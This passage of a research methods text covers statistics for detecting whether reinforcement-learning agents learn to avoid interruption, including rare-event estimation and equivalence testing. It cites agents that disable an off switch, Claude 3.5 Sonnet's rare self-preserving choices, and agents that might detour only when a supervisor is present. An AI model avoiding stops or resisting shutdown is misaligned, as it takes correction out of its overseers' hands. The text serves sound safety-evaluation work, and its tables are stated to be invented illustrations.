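Welch's test compares the average detour share of the two groups. It works best when the results are roughly bell-shaped or there are many runs, but route-choice experiments often have few runs and results that are not bell-shaped.

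A permutation test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the interruptions had no effect, it wouldn't matter which runs were labeled "interrupted". The test therefore shuffles the labels among the runs many times, recalculates the difference in averages each time, and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. It has to shuffle labels among whole runs, because shuffling them among individual episodes would wrongly treat the episodes as independent.

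Fisher's exact test needs a yes or no for each run, such as whether the agent takes the detour in more than half of its test episodes. Suppose there are 20 runs per group, no baseline agent avoids the corridor, and five interrupted agents do. If the interruptions had no effect, the chance that all five avoiders would fall in the interrupted group is:

(20 ÷ 40) × (19 ÷ 39) × (18 ÷ 38) × (17 ÷ 37) × (16 ÷ 36) = 0.0236

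Doubling this, to allow for an equally extreme result in the other direction, gives p = 0.047. With four avoiders, p is 0.106, so the comparison needs at least five to reach significance at the 5 per cent level. If one baseline agent takes the detour, it needs at least seven.

This table compares the p-values from the three tests for some invented results. In the first three rows, every agent takes one route all the time:

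| Result | Welch | Permutation | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 runs per group: 0 baseline avoiders, 4 interrupted | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 20 runs per group: 0 baseline avoiders, 5 interrupted | 0.02 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 5 runs per group: 0 baseline avoiders, 5 interrupted | undefined | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 5 runs per group: detour shares of 0, 0, 2, 5 and 10% against 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40% | below 0.001 | 0.008 | 1 |

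When each agent keeps to one route, the permutation test and Fisher's test are the same calculation. Welch's test is more lenient, and four avoiders would be significant under it. It can't be computed for the third row, the clearest result in the table, because neither group has any variation, so the standard error is zero.

In the last row, every interrupted agent takes the detour more often than every baseline agent, but Fisher's test doesn't detect the difference. No agent takes the detour more than half the time, so all ten count as "no". A lower cut-off would have revealed the difference, but it would be valid only if the experimenter had chosen it before seeing the results. The permutation test is the best general choice for route shares because it needs no cut-off. Fisher's test is easier to check by hand and works well when each agent clearly favours one route.

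*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) advises against permutation tests with fewer than 10 runs per group, because the paper's own test produced too many false positives. That advice seems to reflect the version of the test used in the paper. With two runs per group, a small difference came out significant 30 per cent of the time. But there are only six ways to assign the labels to two runs per group, so the p-value of an exact test can't be lower than 1/3. The minimum is 0.1 with three runs per group and 0.029 with four.

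Their simulations do support a warning about the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks and is often used for data that aren't bell-shaped. When two groups with two-peaked results had the same median but different spreads, the test gave false positives more than 10 per cent of the time, regardless of the number of runs. Interruptions could easily produce such a difference in spread if all the baseline agents take one route and the interrupted agents split between two.

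These calculations also show that the clearest results in the off-switch gridworld did not need more runs. In the smaller set of runs that Langlois and Everitt reported, all 10 ordinary Sarsa agents disabled the switch and none of the 10 Q-learning agents did. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 1 in 90,000 for that difference. Möhn's cart experiment is the opposite case, because the sign of the effect changed between repeats.

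### Using the same seeds in both groups

Experimenters can pair training runs as well as test episodes by starting an interrupted agent and a baseline agent from the same random seed. If some seeds tend to produce agents that take the detour with or without interruptions, subtracting one result from the other removes that tendency. When both groups have the same spread and the correlation between partners is r, pairing multiplies the standard error of the difference by √(1 − r). At r = 0.9, a paired experiment needs a tenth as many runs as an unpaired one to reach the same standard error.

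Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained agents in a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. Results from runs that shared a seed had correlations from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the income reduced a standard index of wealth inequality by 0.039. Pairing the runs by seed gave a range of −0.052 to −0.027 for this change. Treating the same 44 runs as unrelated gave a range of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

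Interruptions might not leave such a strong correlation. The first stop changes what the agent experiences next, and from then on the paired runs may have little in common except their initial weights. Using separate random number generators for the agent and the environment, which Patterson and colleagues also recommend, may keep the correlation higher. Pairing doesn't change the precision of the estimate if the correlation is zero, and reduces it if the correlation is negative.

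For yes-or-no results, the benefit of pairing runs by seed depends on the baseline. Suppose 8 of 20 baseline agents and 14 of 20 interrupted agents take the detour. Fisher's test gives p = 0.11. But if the same eight seeds lead to the detour in both groups, six pairs differ, all in the direction of avoidance. The chance of six differences in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03, so the paired test detects the change. If no baseline agent takes the detour, the groups have no shared tendency for pairing to remove. The paired test then needs six avoiders for a significant result, one more than the unpaired test.

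### Testing many states at once

A log of positions lets the experimenter compare visits to every state. In a maze with 100 cells, testing each cell at a 5 per cent false-positive rate would flag five cells on average even if interruptions had no effect. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.4 per cent.

The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend for multiple comparisons, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 100 cells, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0005. With 20 runs per group and no avoiders in the baseline, a significant difference then requires 10 avoiding agents instead of 5.

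Bonferroni is too strict when the states are closely related. An agent that enters a corridor usually visits all of its cells, so 10 tests on 10 corridor cells may amount to the same test repeated 10 times. A permutation test can take this into account:

1. Calculate the visit difference in every state and note the largest.
2. Shuffle the group labels among whole runs, recalculate every difference and note the largest again.
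3. Repeat the shuffle several thousand times.
4. Count a state as significant only if its real difference exceeds the largest shuffled difference in at least 95 per cent of shuffles.

The shuffles keep each run's complete record of visits together, so they preserve the relationships between states. If the 100 cells formed a single corridor that each agent either crossed completely or never entered, five avoiders would still be enough. If some states vary much more than others, dividing each difference by its standard error first prevents the noisiest states from setting the threshold for the others.

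Another method is to claim avoidance only if several states show a significant difference. Colas and colleagues propose this for comparing two algorithms at many points during training, but the arithmetic also works for states. Suppose the experimenter tests 10 corridor cells at a threshold of 0.025 and requires at least five to be significant. Without a real effect, the expected number of false positives is 0.25, so the chance of five or more can't exceed 0.25 ÷ 5 = 0.05, even if the cells' results are correlated.

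The simplest solution is to choose one measure before training, such as the detour share at a particular decision state. Trying the visit rate, occupancy and time to first entry and reporting whichever shows a difference is also multiple testing, as is checking the agents at several points in training and picking one afterwards. An experimenter who doesn't know which state to test can search one set of runs for the state with the largest difference, then test only that state in a new set of runs.

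### Recent advice and language models

Recent studies put less weight on a fixed number of runs and more on measuring the spread of results for each task. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must learn within safety limits, compares estimates from 2 to 20 seeds. On average, the width of the confidence interval fell from about 90 per cent at two seeds to 40 per cent at three and 22 per cent at five. *CRAX* reports little benefit beyond five seeds on most tasks but uses ten for its main results.

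On two of the eight tasks in their data, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree. An experimenter who stopped as soon as the results looked consistent would have been most confident on those two tasks.

Language models are expensive to train, and studies of them often use only three runs. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs of an agent that writes machine-learning code reached success rates of 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8 per cent. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a small model to find items on a screen, reports differences of less than one point between three runs on each of its tests. With differences this small, three runs might seem to be enough for language models.

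These figures are averages over many tasks, but a particular behaviour can vary much more. The agents that Sahu and Pandey trained to click the filter did so between 0 and 86 per cent of the time. In an earlier draft, they concluded from 0 successes in 14 attempts that this kind of training could not teach the click, but they withdrew the claim after more runs. The rates in one set of 10 runs seemed to cluster around 9 and 80 per cent, although a formal test for two peaks was inconclusive (p = 0.07). They calculate that distinguishing two methods 18 percentage points apart would take about 46 runs per group. Taking the detour is more like this single click than like an average score, so the small spread in overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many runs a test for avoidance needs.

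Changing only the seed may also miss much of the variation between runs. A gridworld agent gathers its own experience, so a new seed leads to new data, but language-model researchers often train every run on the same batch of examples. Sahu and Pandey trained agents on three separate batches with eight seeds each. The seed accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance, while the choice of batch accounted for 48 per cent on the hardest task. When they drew subsets from one batch instead of collecting new ones, the standard deviation halved from 0.36 to 0.18, and none of 24 runs scored below 10 per cent, compared with 3 of 10 when the data were new. In a test for avoidance, each run should therefore have its own sample of tasks and its own random schedule of interruptions.

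In both three-run studies, every run also started from the same partly trained model. Their results show how much the last stage of training varies, but a different starting model might respond to interruptions differently. A claim about language models in general would require several starting models, and the sample size would be the number of starting models, not the total number of runs.

Some studies use "run" to mean a repeated test of one finished agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement, but the agent is not retrained between them. These repeats measure a particular agent more precisely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) finds that, for a fine-tuned model, the variation between training runs is about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

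## How can rare avoidance be detected, and when can it be ruled out?

An average detour share of 1 per cent can come from two very different groups of agents. One training run in a hundred may produce an agent that always takes the detour, or every agent may take it in one episode out of a hundred. Suppose an experimenter trains 20 agents and tests each for 1,000 episodes. If every agent takes the detour occasionally, the experimenter will see about 200 detours. If one run in a hundred produces an agent that always takes it, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the 20 agents does, and then the experimenter will see no detours however long the tests run.

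### Avoidance in a few training runs

With 20 runs in each group and no avoiders in the baseline, Fisher's test needs five avoiding runs to reach significance. The power of the comparison is the chance of getting at least five. If each interrupted run has probability p of producing an avoider, then:

power = 1 − Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 20.

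| Interrupted runs that avoid | Chance of at least one avoider in 20 runs | Chance of at least five (power) | Runs per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 99% | 12 |
| 25% | 99.7% | 59% | 31 |
| 10% | 88% | 4% | 78 |

The last column allows for a stricter requirement in larger experiments, since with 25 or more runs per group Fisher's test needs six avoiders.

If a tenth of training runs produce an agent that avoids interruption, the experimenter will probably train at least one such agent but will almost never find a statistically significant difference. It is still worth examining that agent by retraining copies saved before its first stop, some with stops and some without.

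Extra baseline runs can also make rare avoidance easier to detect. Suppose 200 baseline agents never take the detour and 2 of 20 interrupted agents do. If interruptions had no effect, the chance that both avoiders would be in the interrupted group is (20 ÷ 220) × (19 ÷ 219), or 0.008, and doubling it gives a p-value of 0.016. Two avoiders are now enough for a significant result, so the power at a 10 per cent avoidance rate rises from 4 to 61 per cent. The same baseline can be reused in later experiments with other kinds of interruption. But extra runs help this much only if baseline agents almost never take the detour. If two of the 200 also took it, the doubled p-value would be 0.08.

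### Avoidance in a few episodes

If an agent takes the detour with probability p in each episode, it takes it in none of n independent episodes with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one detour, this has to fall to 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 episodes, a test needs about 3,000 episodes. For very reliable agents, testing can take more episodes than training. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. The median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall would take about 330,000 episodes, while training had used fewer than 300,000.

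The experimenter can divide the 3,000 episodes among 20 agents only if they all avoid at about the same rate. Suppose one training run in 20 produces an agent that takes the detour in 2 per cent of episodes, and the other agents never take it. The average rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of seeing a detour in 20 tests of 150 episodes drops from 95 to 62 per cent. The design effect describes this problem, and longer tests can raise that chance only to 64 per cent.

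Seeing a detour is also easier than showing that interruptions made detours more common. If baseline agents take the detour in 1 of every 1,000 episodes and interrupted agents in 2, a comparison needs about 23,500 episodes per group for 80 per cent power, even if the episodes are independent.

Some agents avoid interruption only in particular situations, such as when they start in one corner of a maze. If there are 1,000 possible starting positions, 1,000 random draws will miss a given position 37 per cent of the time. In a small gridworld, it is better to test every starting position once.

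### What a result of zero can rule out

If none of n runs avoids, the true share of avoiding runs could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the share π at which a result of zero would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − π)^n = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. When π is small, ln(1 − π) is close to −π, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

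For 20 runs without an avoider, the exact limit is 13.9 per cent and the rule of three gives 15. An experimenter who saw no avoidance in 20 runs therefore can't rule out that one run in eight produces an agent that always avoids. None of Langlois and Everitt's 15 Q-learning agents disabled the off switch, which gives a limit of 18 per cent. Their 100 runs of the choice between reality and simulation give a limit of 3 per cent.

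Testing the same 20 agents for longer doesn't lower the 13.9 per cent upper bound. If each agent completes 1,000 episodes without a detour, its detour rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, but the next training run could still produce an agent that avoids interruption.

Researchers can also use the formula to plan how many runs they need. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that damages the hearing of up to 31 per cent of patients. If seven patients take a protective treatment with the drug and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that the treatment brings the rate below 31 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that avoidance occurs in at most 5 per cent of runs, researchers need 59 runs without avoidance. For a limit of 1 per cent, they need 299. If avoidance occurs even once, the planned number of runs is no longer enough. In a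 test of 20 runs, for example, one case raises the limit from 13.9 to 21.6 per cent.

### Testing for indifference

A comparison that finds no significant difference does not show that the agents are indifferent to interruption. Medical researchers have often made the same mistake in interpreting trials. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5 per cent chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and declared the treatments equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

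A reader could make the same error if 4 of 20 interrupted runs showed avoidance and no baseline runs did. The difference isn't significant, but the best estimate of the effect is still 20 percentage points.

To support a claim of indifference, an experimenter can use an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that no test can show an effect to be exactly zero, but a test can reject effects large enough to matter. The experimenter first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest change in the detour share that would matter, and then tests the observed difference D against both ends of the range from −Δ to Δ:

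t₁ = (D + Δ) ÷ SE and t₂ = (D − Δ) ÷ SE

SE is the standard error of the difference. If t₁ is high enough to reject differences of −Δ or below, and t₂ is low enough to reject differences of Δ or above, the groups are equivalent within the margin. At the 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

Suppose the average detour share is 4 per cent in the interrupted group and 2 per cent in the baseline, with standard deviations between runs of 8 and 6 points. The results for a margin of 10 points depend on the number of runs:

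| Runs per group | Difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 points | −1.8 to 5.8 | Equivalent within 10 points |
| 5 | 2 points | −6.4 to 10.4 | Undecided |

Neither difference is significant in an ordinary test, but only the larger experiment supports a claim of indifference. With a margin of 5 points, neither experiment would support that claim.

An experimenter who cares only about avoidance can leave out the lower end and run a single test against Δ. Safe interruptibility requires testing both ends, because the agent should not seek interruptions either.

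Equivalence tests need slightly more data than tests for a difference. If the standard deviation between runs is 20 points and the margin is 10, Lakens's table gives 70 runs per group for 80 per cent power when there is no true difference.

These t-tests can fail when avoidance occurs in only a few runs. If no agent in either group takes the detour, the standard error is zero and the confidence interval runs from 0 to 0, which would seem to prove equivalence within any margin. But the exact upper limit on the avoidance rate after 20 runs without an avoider is still 13.9 per cent, too high to establish equivalence within 10 points. Establishing that would take at least 29 interrupted runs without an avoider.

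A poor experiment also makes equivalence easier to claim. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) calls a trial's ability to detect real differences its assay sensitivity. Without it, two treatments look more alike than they are. For example, if the environment reverses 10 per cent of an agent's choices, a true difference of 10 percentage points in route choice shrinks to 8. The draft describes a three-group trial as a direct check, because comparing an established drug with a placebo shows whether the trial can detect a known effect. An experiment on interruption avoidance can make the same check with a positive control such as ordinary Sarsa.

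### Choosing the margin from the possible harm

The experimenter has to fix the margin before seeing the results, since almost any result would count as equivalent if the margin were wide enough. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis should use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This makes the limits of a small study plain, but it is a poor way to set a safety standard, because the danger of avoidance doesn't depend on how many runs the experimenter could do.

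It is better to start from the harm that one avoided stop could do. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that decides one crash would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of safe driving. A car that crashes more than once in 100 million miles then does more harm than good. For interruptions, a similar calculation gives a break-even detour rate:

break-even rate = B ÷ (q × H)

B is the benefit of one episode, q is the share of episodes in which someone needs to stop the agent, and H is the harm if the agent avoids a needed stop. Suppose a warehouse robot earns $1 per episode, needs to be stopped once in 1,000 episodes, and does $50,000 of damage if it avoids that stop. The break-even avoidance rate, B ÷ (qH), is 1 ÷ (0.001 × 50,000), or 2 per cent. The margin should be well below this, because at break-even the expected damage equals the benefit.

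The formula assumes that the robot avoids stops equally often whether or not they are needed. A robot that takes the detour only when it is about to do damage could have a very low detour rate and still cause nearly all of the harm. In that case, the relevant rate is how often the robot takes the detour in episodes where a stop is needed.

An experimenter can rule out a 2 per cent share of avoiders among trained agents after 149 training runs that produce none. If the possible harm were $5 million, the break-even rate would be 0.02 per cent, and the experimenter would need about 15,000 such runs. Few experimenters could do that many, but an operator who plans to use only one trained agent doesn't need to know how often training produces avoiders. About 15,000 episodes without a detour would rule out a detour rate above 0.02 per cent for that agent, provided the test situations resemble those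 it will meet in use and the agent stops learning. The operator would have to repeat the test after any retraining.

Under an older European Medicines Agency guideline, researchers should justify the margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and no single rule covers all cases. Interruption avoidance has no universal margin either, because a 1 per cent detour rate may be tolerable in a robot that sorts boxes but unacceptable in one that carries chemicals.

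### Getting more from each test

An experimenter can make rare detours easier to measure, without running more episodes, by starting every episode at the decision state. If an agent normally reaches that state in only 5 per cent of episodes, this gives 20 times as many choices. But the agent may behave differently if it lacks the speed, cargo or memory that it would normally arrive with. Restoring complete saved states from earlier episodes, including the agent's memory, reduces this problem. Even so, the test will miss an agent that avoids interruption by never reaching the decision state.

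An evaluator who can read the policy's action probabilities doesn't have to wait for a rare action. If the probability of turning towards the button is 0.001, the evaluator can read it directly, whereas estimating it to within about 10 per cent by counting would take 100,000 visits. The probabilities must come from the policy as the agent will use it, including any randomness added in operation. This method doesn't work for an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, because its probabilities are all 0 or 1. The difference between the Q-values of the two routes can show how close such an agent is to switching.

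Neither method helps to find a rare training run. Reducing the reward agents lose by taking the detour during training can help, because it may turn a few avoiding runs into many. In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state world, for example, raising an avoiding agent's reward from 0.9 to 0.95 per step would halve the loss, and avoidance would become worthwhile at an interruption probability of 0.15 instead of 0.3. Finding avoidance in the modified task shows that the algorithm can learn it, but not how often it does so in the original task. The loss shouldn't fall to zero, because baseline agents would then have no reason to prefer either route, and the extra variation between runs would hide the effect.

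### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the experimenter makes the rare behaviour common and then corrects for having done so. The test uses a modified policy, called the proposal, that takes the detour more often than the agent does. Each detour then counts with a weight:

weight = (probability of the episode's actions under the agent's policy) ÷ (their probability under the proposal)

Suppose a single action starts the detour, and the agent takes it with probability 0.001. If the proposal raises that probability to 0.5, each detour has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002. About 50 of 100 test episodes will contain a detour, so the estimate will be about 50 × 0.002 ÷ 100, or 0.001. Its standard error is about 10 per cent of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 episodes to be as precise. In this simple case, the experimenter could read the probability from the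 policy, but importance sampling also works when a detour depends on many actions and on chance events.

The average over many repeated tests is correct as long as the proposal can produce every detour that the agent can, but a single test can still be badly wrong. Suppose the agent has two detours, one with probability 0.0009 and one with probability 0.0001, and the proposal makes only the second more common. The first detour won't appear in 91 per cent of tests with 100 episodes. In those tests, the estimate will be about 0.0001, a tenth of the true total, and its small standard error will make it look reliable.

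Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and warn that small differences at each step add up over a long sequence, because the weight is the product of the ratios at every step. The weight is about 130 if the agent's probability is 5 per cent higher than the proposal's at each of 100 steps, and 0.006 if it is 5 per cent lower. A few episodes can therefore dominate the estimate.

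One safeguard is to choose at random, before each episode, whether the agent's own policy or the proposal controls the whole episode. If each is equally likely and the weights use the average of the two policies' probabilities, no weight can exceed 2. The proposal could be an agent known to avoid interruption, such as one trained with ordinary Sarsa. If it takes a different detour from the agent under test, the experimenter loses only half of the episodes.

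### Searching with weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling to choose starting conditions instead of actions. They wanted to start episodes in conditions where the agent was likely to fail, but the final agent failed too rarely for a program to learn which conditions those were. So they trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from each starting condition, using data from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often.

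The program searched for failures by drawing many starting conditions at random and running the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. Finding a fall this way took 33 episodes for the median humanoid agent, compared with 110,000 in random testing. Finding a crash for a simulated racing car took 5 episodes, compared with 1,000.

To estimate the failure rate, the program accepted each randomly drawn starting condition with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. A condition with a predicted risk of 1 in 100, for example, had a 1 in 10 chance of being accepted. The program then gave more weight to failures from conditions that were less likely to be accepted. For the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three of its true value 95 per cent of the time, while random testing needed 510,000.

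The method assumes that earlier agents fail in similar ways to the final one. This is reasonable for falls, which become rarer as the agent learns, but agents learn to avoid interruptions during training. An agent early in training may not avoid them yet, and its detours may be aimless wandering. Agents trained with more frequent stops or a shorter detour would probably provide better examples. But if they take the detour for different reasons than the final agent does, the search will focus on the wrong situations.

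A directed search has to use the same effort on the baseline of uninterrupted agents. If it finds a starting position from which an interrupted agent takes the detour, a search among uninterrupted agents might find one too. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure doesn't give its probability, and that failures found by one search method may not carry over to another.

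### Recent estimates for language models

Rare behaviour matters more in language models because people send them billions of queries a day. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of them when it gave its most likely answer to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it complied at least once with 74 per cent.

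Angell and colleagues sampled from a model whose internal activations they had altered to make harmful answers more likely. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it relies on a language model that judges the answers and can misclassify them. They tested it only on single replies, not on long tasks. An estimate for one request may also be a poor guide to similar ones, since rewording one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28 per cent.

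Yang and colleagues train a changed copy of the model as the proposal. This requires a score that can guide the training towards the rare behaviour, but no examples of that behaviour. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion. In the tests that were easiest to check, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small older model, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16. That is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in 100 million from 1 in 10,000, but not to compare two groups of agents whose rates differ by a factor of two.

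Another method, adapted from statistical physics in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026), searches for rare outputs by making a chain of small changes guided by a score. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found none of them. Finding nothing in a directed search therefore doesn't put an upper limit on an event's probability. The rule of three gives such a limit, but only for random samples.

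*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method for models available only through an online interface. It estimates how often prompts drawn from a stated distribution lead to severe behaviour. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling where both were feasible, but its accuracy for much rarer behaviour is untested. The estimates also depend on the chosen distribution of prompts, just as a detour rate depends on where the episodes start.

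Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest cases in a small sample. One of their tests concerned self-preservation, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two actions, one of which would keep it from being taken offline. They varied the instructions that set the model's role and read the probability p of the self-preserving choice under each. They converted each probability to a score:

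ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of cases scoring above ψ should fall roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. The researchers fitted a line to the top ten scores and extended it to estimate how often even higher scores would occur. In the samples they used, no instructions had pushed the probability of a misaligned choice above 50 per cent. Their forecasts of how often instructions would do so were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average across self-preservation and two other kinds of misaligned action. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all of the scores was wrong by a factor of more than 12,000.

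An experimenter could apply the same method to the detour probabilities from 1,000 random starting positions to estimate how many of 100,000 positions would make the detour more likely than not. But Jones and colleagues assume that the test cases and the later ones come from the same distribution, and a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which cases were sampled. If an agent takes the detour only when it sees a supervisor, and no supervisor appears in the 1,000 test cases, the fitted line won't reveal this behavior.

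## How can avoidance of interruption be told apart from an ordinary change of route?

Interrupted agents may have learned nothing about being stopped, even if they take the detour far more often than the baseline and the comparison has enough training runs to rule out chance. Stops also cut practice short, send agents back to the start and change the data they learn from, and any of these can alter a route. To find the cause, an experimenter can vary the stops in ways that would change the result under one explanation but not another.

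### Changes of route without a response to the stop

If an operator often stops an agent in a corridor, for example on nine entries out of ten, the agent gets little practice at what lies beyond. It may settle on another route simply because it learned to finish that one first.

Pronovost and colleagues saw the effect of lost practice when they added random stops to the training of their simulated spacecraft. The stops could happen anywhere, so the agents had no safe area to learn to prefer. Agents trained with their method but without stops landed successfully in 99 per cent of tests. The success rate fell to 92 per cent when a training flight of normal length had an 80 per cent chance of at least one stop, and to 61 per cent when that chance was 99 per cent. They attribute the decline to the agents no longer experiencing the later parts of the flight. Each stop also carried a penalty of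 1 point, so lost practice may not explain all of the decline.

Interruptions that return an agent to the start can also make it learn faster. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) trained Q-learning agents in an empty 120-by-120 grid, with a reward only at a goal 40 steps away. At each training step, the program returned the agent to the start with a fixed probability. The agent kept its Q-values, and the algorithm did not learn from the jump. Across 2,048 seeds, agents with a moderate reset rate typically found a near-optimal route in fewer training steps than agents without resets.

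The resets cut off long, aimless wandering, so the agents reached the goal more often. The journeys that reached it were also more direct, so knowledge of the reward spread back to the start in fewer episodes. But very frequent resets stopped too many agents before they arrived.

In a second task, the start and the goal were 20 columns apart at the bottom of a grid, with a cliff between them and wind that occasionally blew towards it. Resets again sped up learning but did not change the route the agents ended up with. Lowering the discount factor, by contrast, made the best route longer and further from the edge. Like a reset, a fall from the cliff returned the agent to the start, but the algorithm learned from the fall, which carried a 100-point penalty.

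Resets can speed up learning, so if an experimenter compares routes after a fixed number of training steps, the interrupted agents may be close to their final route while the uninterrupted agents are still exploring. If the final route happens to miss the interruptible states, the difference will look like avoidance. Zhou and colleagues reset their agents with the same probability in every state, whereas an operator's stops usually cluster in a few places and would affect practice less evenly. The benefit of resets also depends on the reward. In a task where a car has to build up momentum to leave a deep valley, resets helped when only reaching the goal earned points, but not when each step lost a point. The off-switch gridworld also penalizes each step, so resets may matter less there.

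The way the software records the end of an episode can also change a route. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard interface for training environments, distinguishes termination from truncation. The algorithm assigns zero value to everything that would have followed a termination, but after a truncation it uses an estimate of the last state's value, as though the episode could have continued.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of handling a time limit in a small grid, with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. An agent that treated the time limit as a termination, and couldn't tell how much time was left, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach. When the algorithm instead estimated the value of the last state, the agent headed for the most rewarding goal. Neither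 agent was avoiding the time limit, because every episode ended after three steps wherever the agent went.

Agents can learn to avoid real stops just because each stop is recorded as a termination. Pronovost and colleagues fine-tuned a landing policy this way, with no penalty for stops. The agents still learned to avoid them, and their success rate collapsed. The researchers recommend recording stops as truncations instead. Whether terminations lead an agent to avoid stops or seek them depends on what it would otherwise have earned. In a maze where the agent earns 50 points at the goal and loses 1 point per step, a termination is a loss to an agent near the goal but a gain to one more than 50 steps away.

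Deleting the interrupted episodes can bias the agent towards the states where it is stopped. Orseau and Armstrong warn of this bias and refer to a small example in which the agent has two options. The first gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1/3 on average, for example if it leads half the time to a state with a reward of 2/3 and half the time to a state with no reward. An operator always stops the agent in the worse state, and the program deletes those episodes. In the remaining data, the second option always gives 2/3, so the agent switches to it and enters the interruptible state more often than before.

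With these payoffs, the agent switches once the operator stops it on more than two thirds of its visits to the worse state. The visit difference is then negative, as if the agent were seeking interruption, although its training data contain very few or no stops. Restoring the deleted episodes and retraining the agent would reveal the cause.

Operators also tend to intervene where something can go wrong, so stops and hazards often occur in the same places. Training both groups with the same hazard removes its direct effect from the comparison, but the stops may still change what the agents learn about it. In the cliff task, if an operator caught the agent before every fall, the agent would never receive the 100-point penalty for falling. The interrupted agents might then walk closer to the edge than the baseline agents, without having learned anything about the operator.

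Finally, two routes may be equally good. In the empty grid used by Zhou and colleagues, about 138 billion different shortest paths lead to a goal 20 cells across and 20 cells up. When routes tie, a very small influence can decide between them, including slightly more practice on one route. An experiment with tied routes is therefore very sensitive to the effect of stops, but it can't show how much reward an agent would give up to avoid one. Measuring that requires the route without stops to be longer.

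### The break-even detour

How much longer can be calculated from the reward. Take the off-switch gridworld of Leike and colleagues, with 50 points at the goal and −1 per step for up to 100 steps. Let L be the length of the direct path, p the probability of a stop on it, and k the number of extra steps on a detour without stops. A stopped agent loses 100 points in total. The average rewards are:

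- direct path: (1 − p) × (50 − L) − 100p = 50 − L − p(150 − L)
- detour: 50 − L − k

The detour pays if:

k < p(150 − L)

If L is 10 and k is 6, the detour increases expected reward when 140p is more than 6, so avoidance should begin near p = 4.3 per cent. In the original maze, where L is 8 and k is 4, the threshold is 2.8 per cent. The actual stop probability there is 50 per cent, so any detour of fewer than 71 extra steps would increase expected reward. A2C's four-step detour is therefore what we would expect from an agent that maximises reward, and it doesn't show whether the agent would also take a detour that lost more reward than it saved by avoiding the stop.

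The formula uses undiscounted rewards, but Leike and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99. Discounting reduces the loss from a stop, because much of that loss comes late in the episode. It also makes a delay in reaching the goal more expensive. Both effects raise the threshold, as these figures for a direct path of 10 steps show:

| Extra steps | Threshold without discounting | Threshold with a factor of 0.99 |
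|---|---|---|
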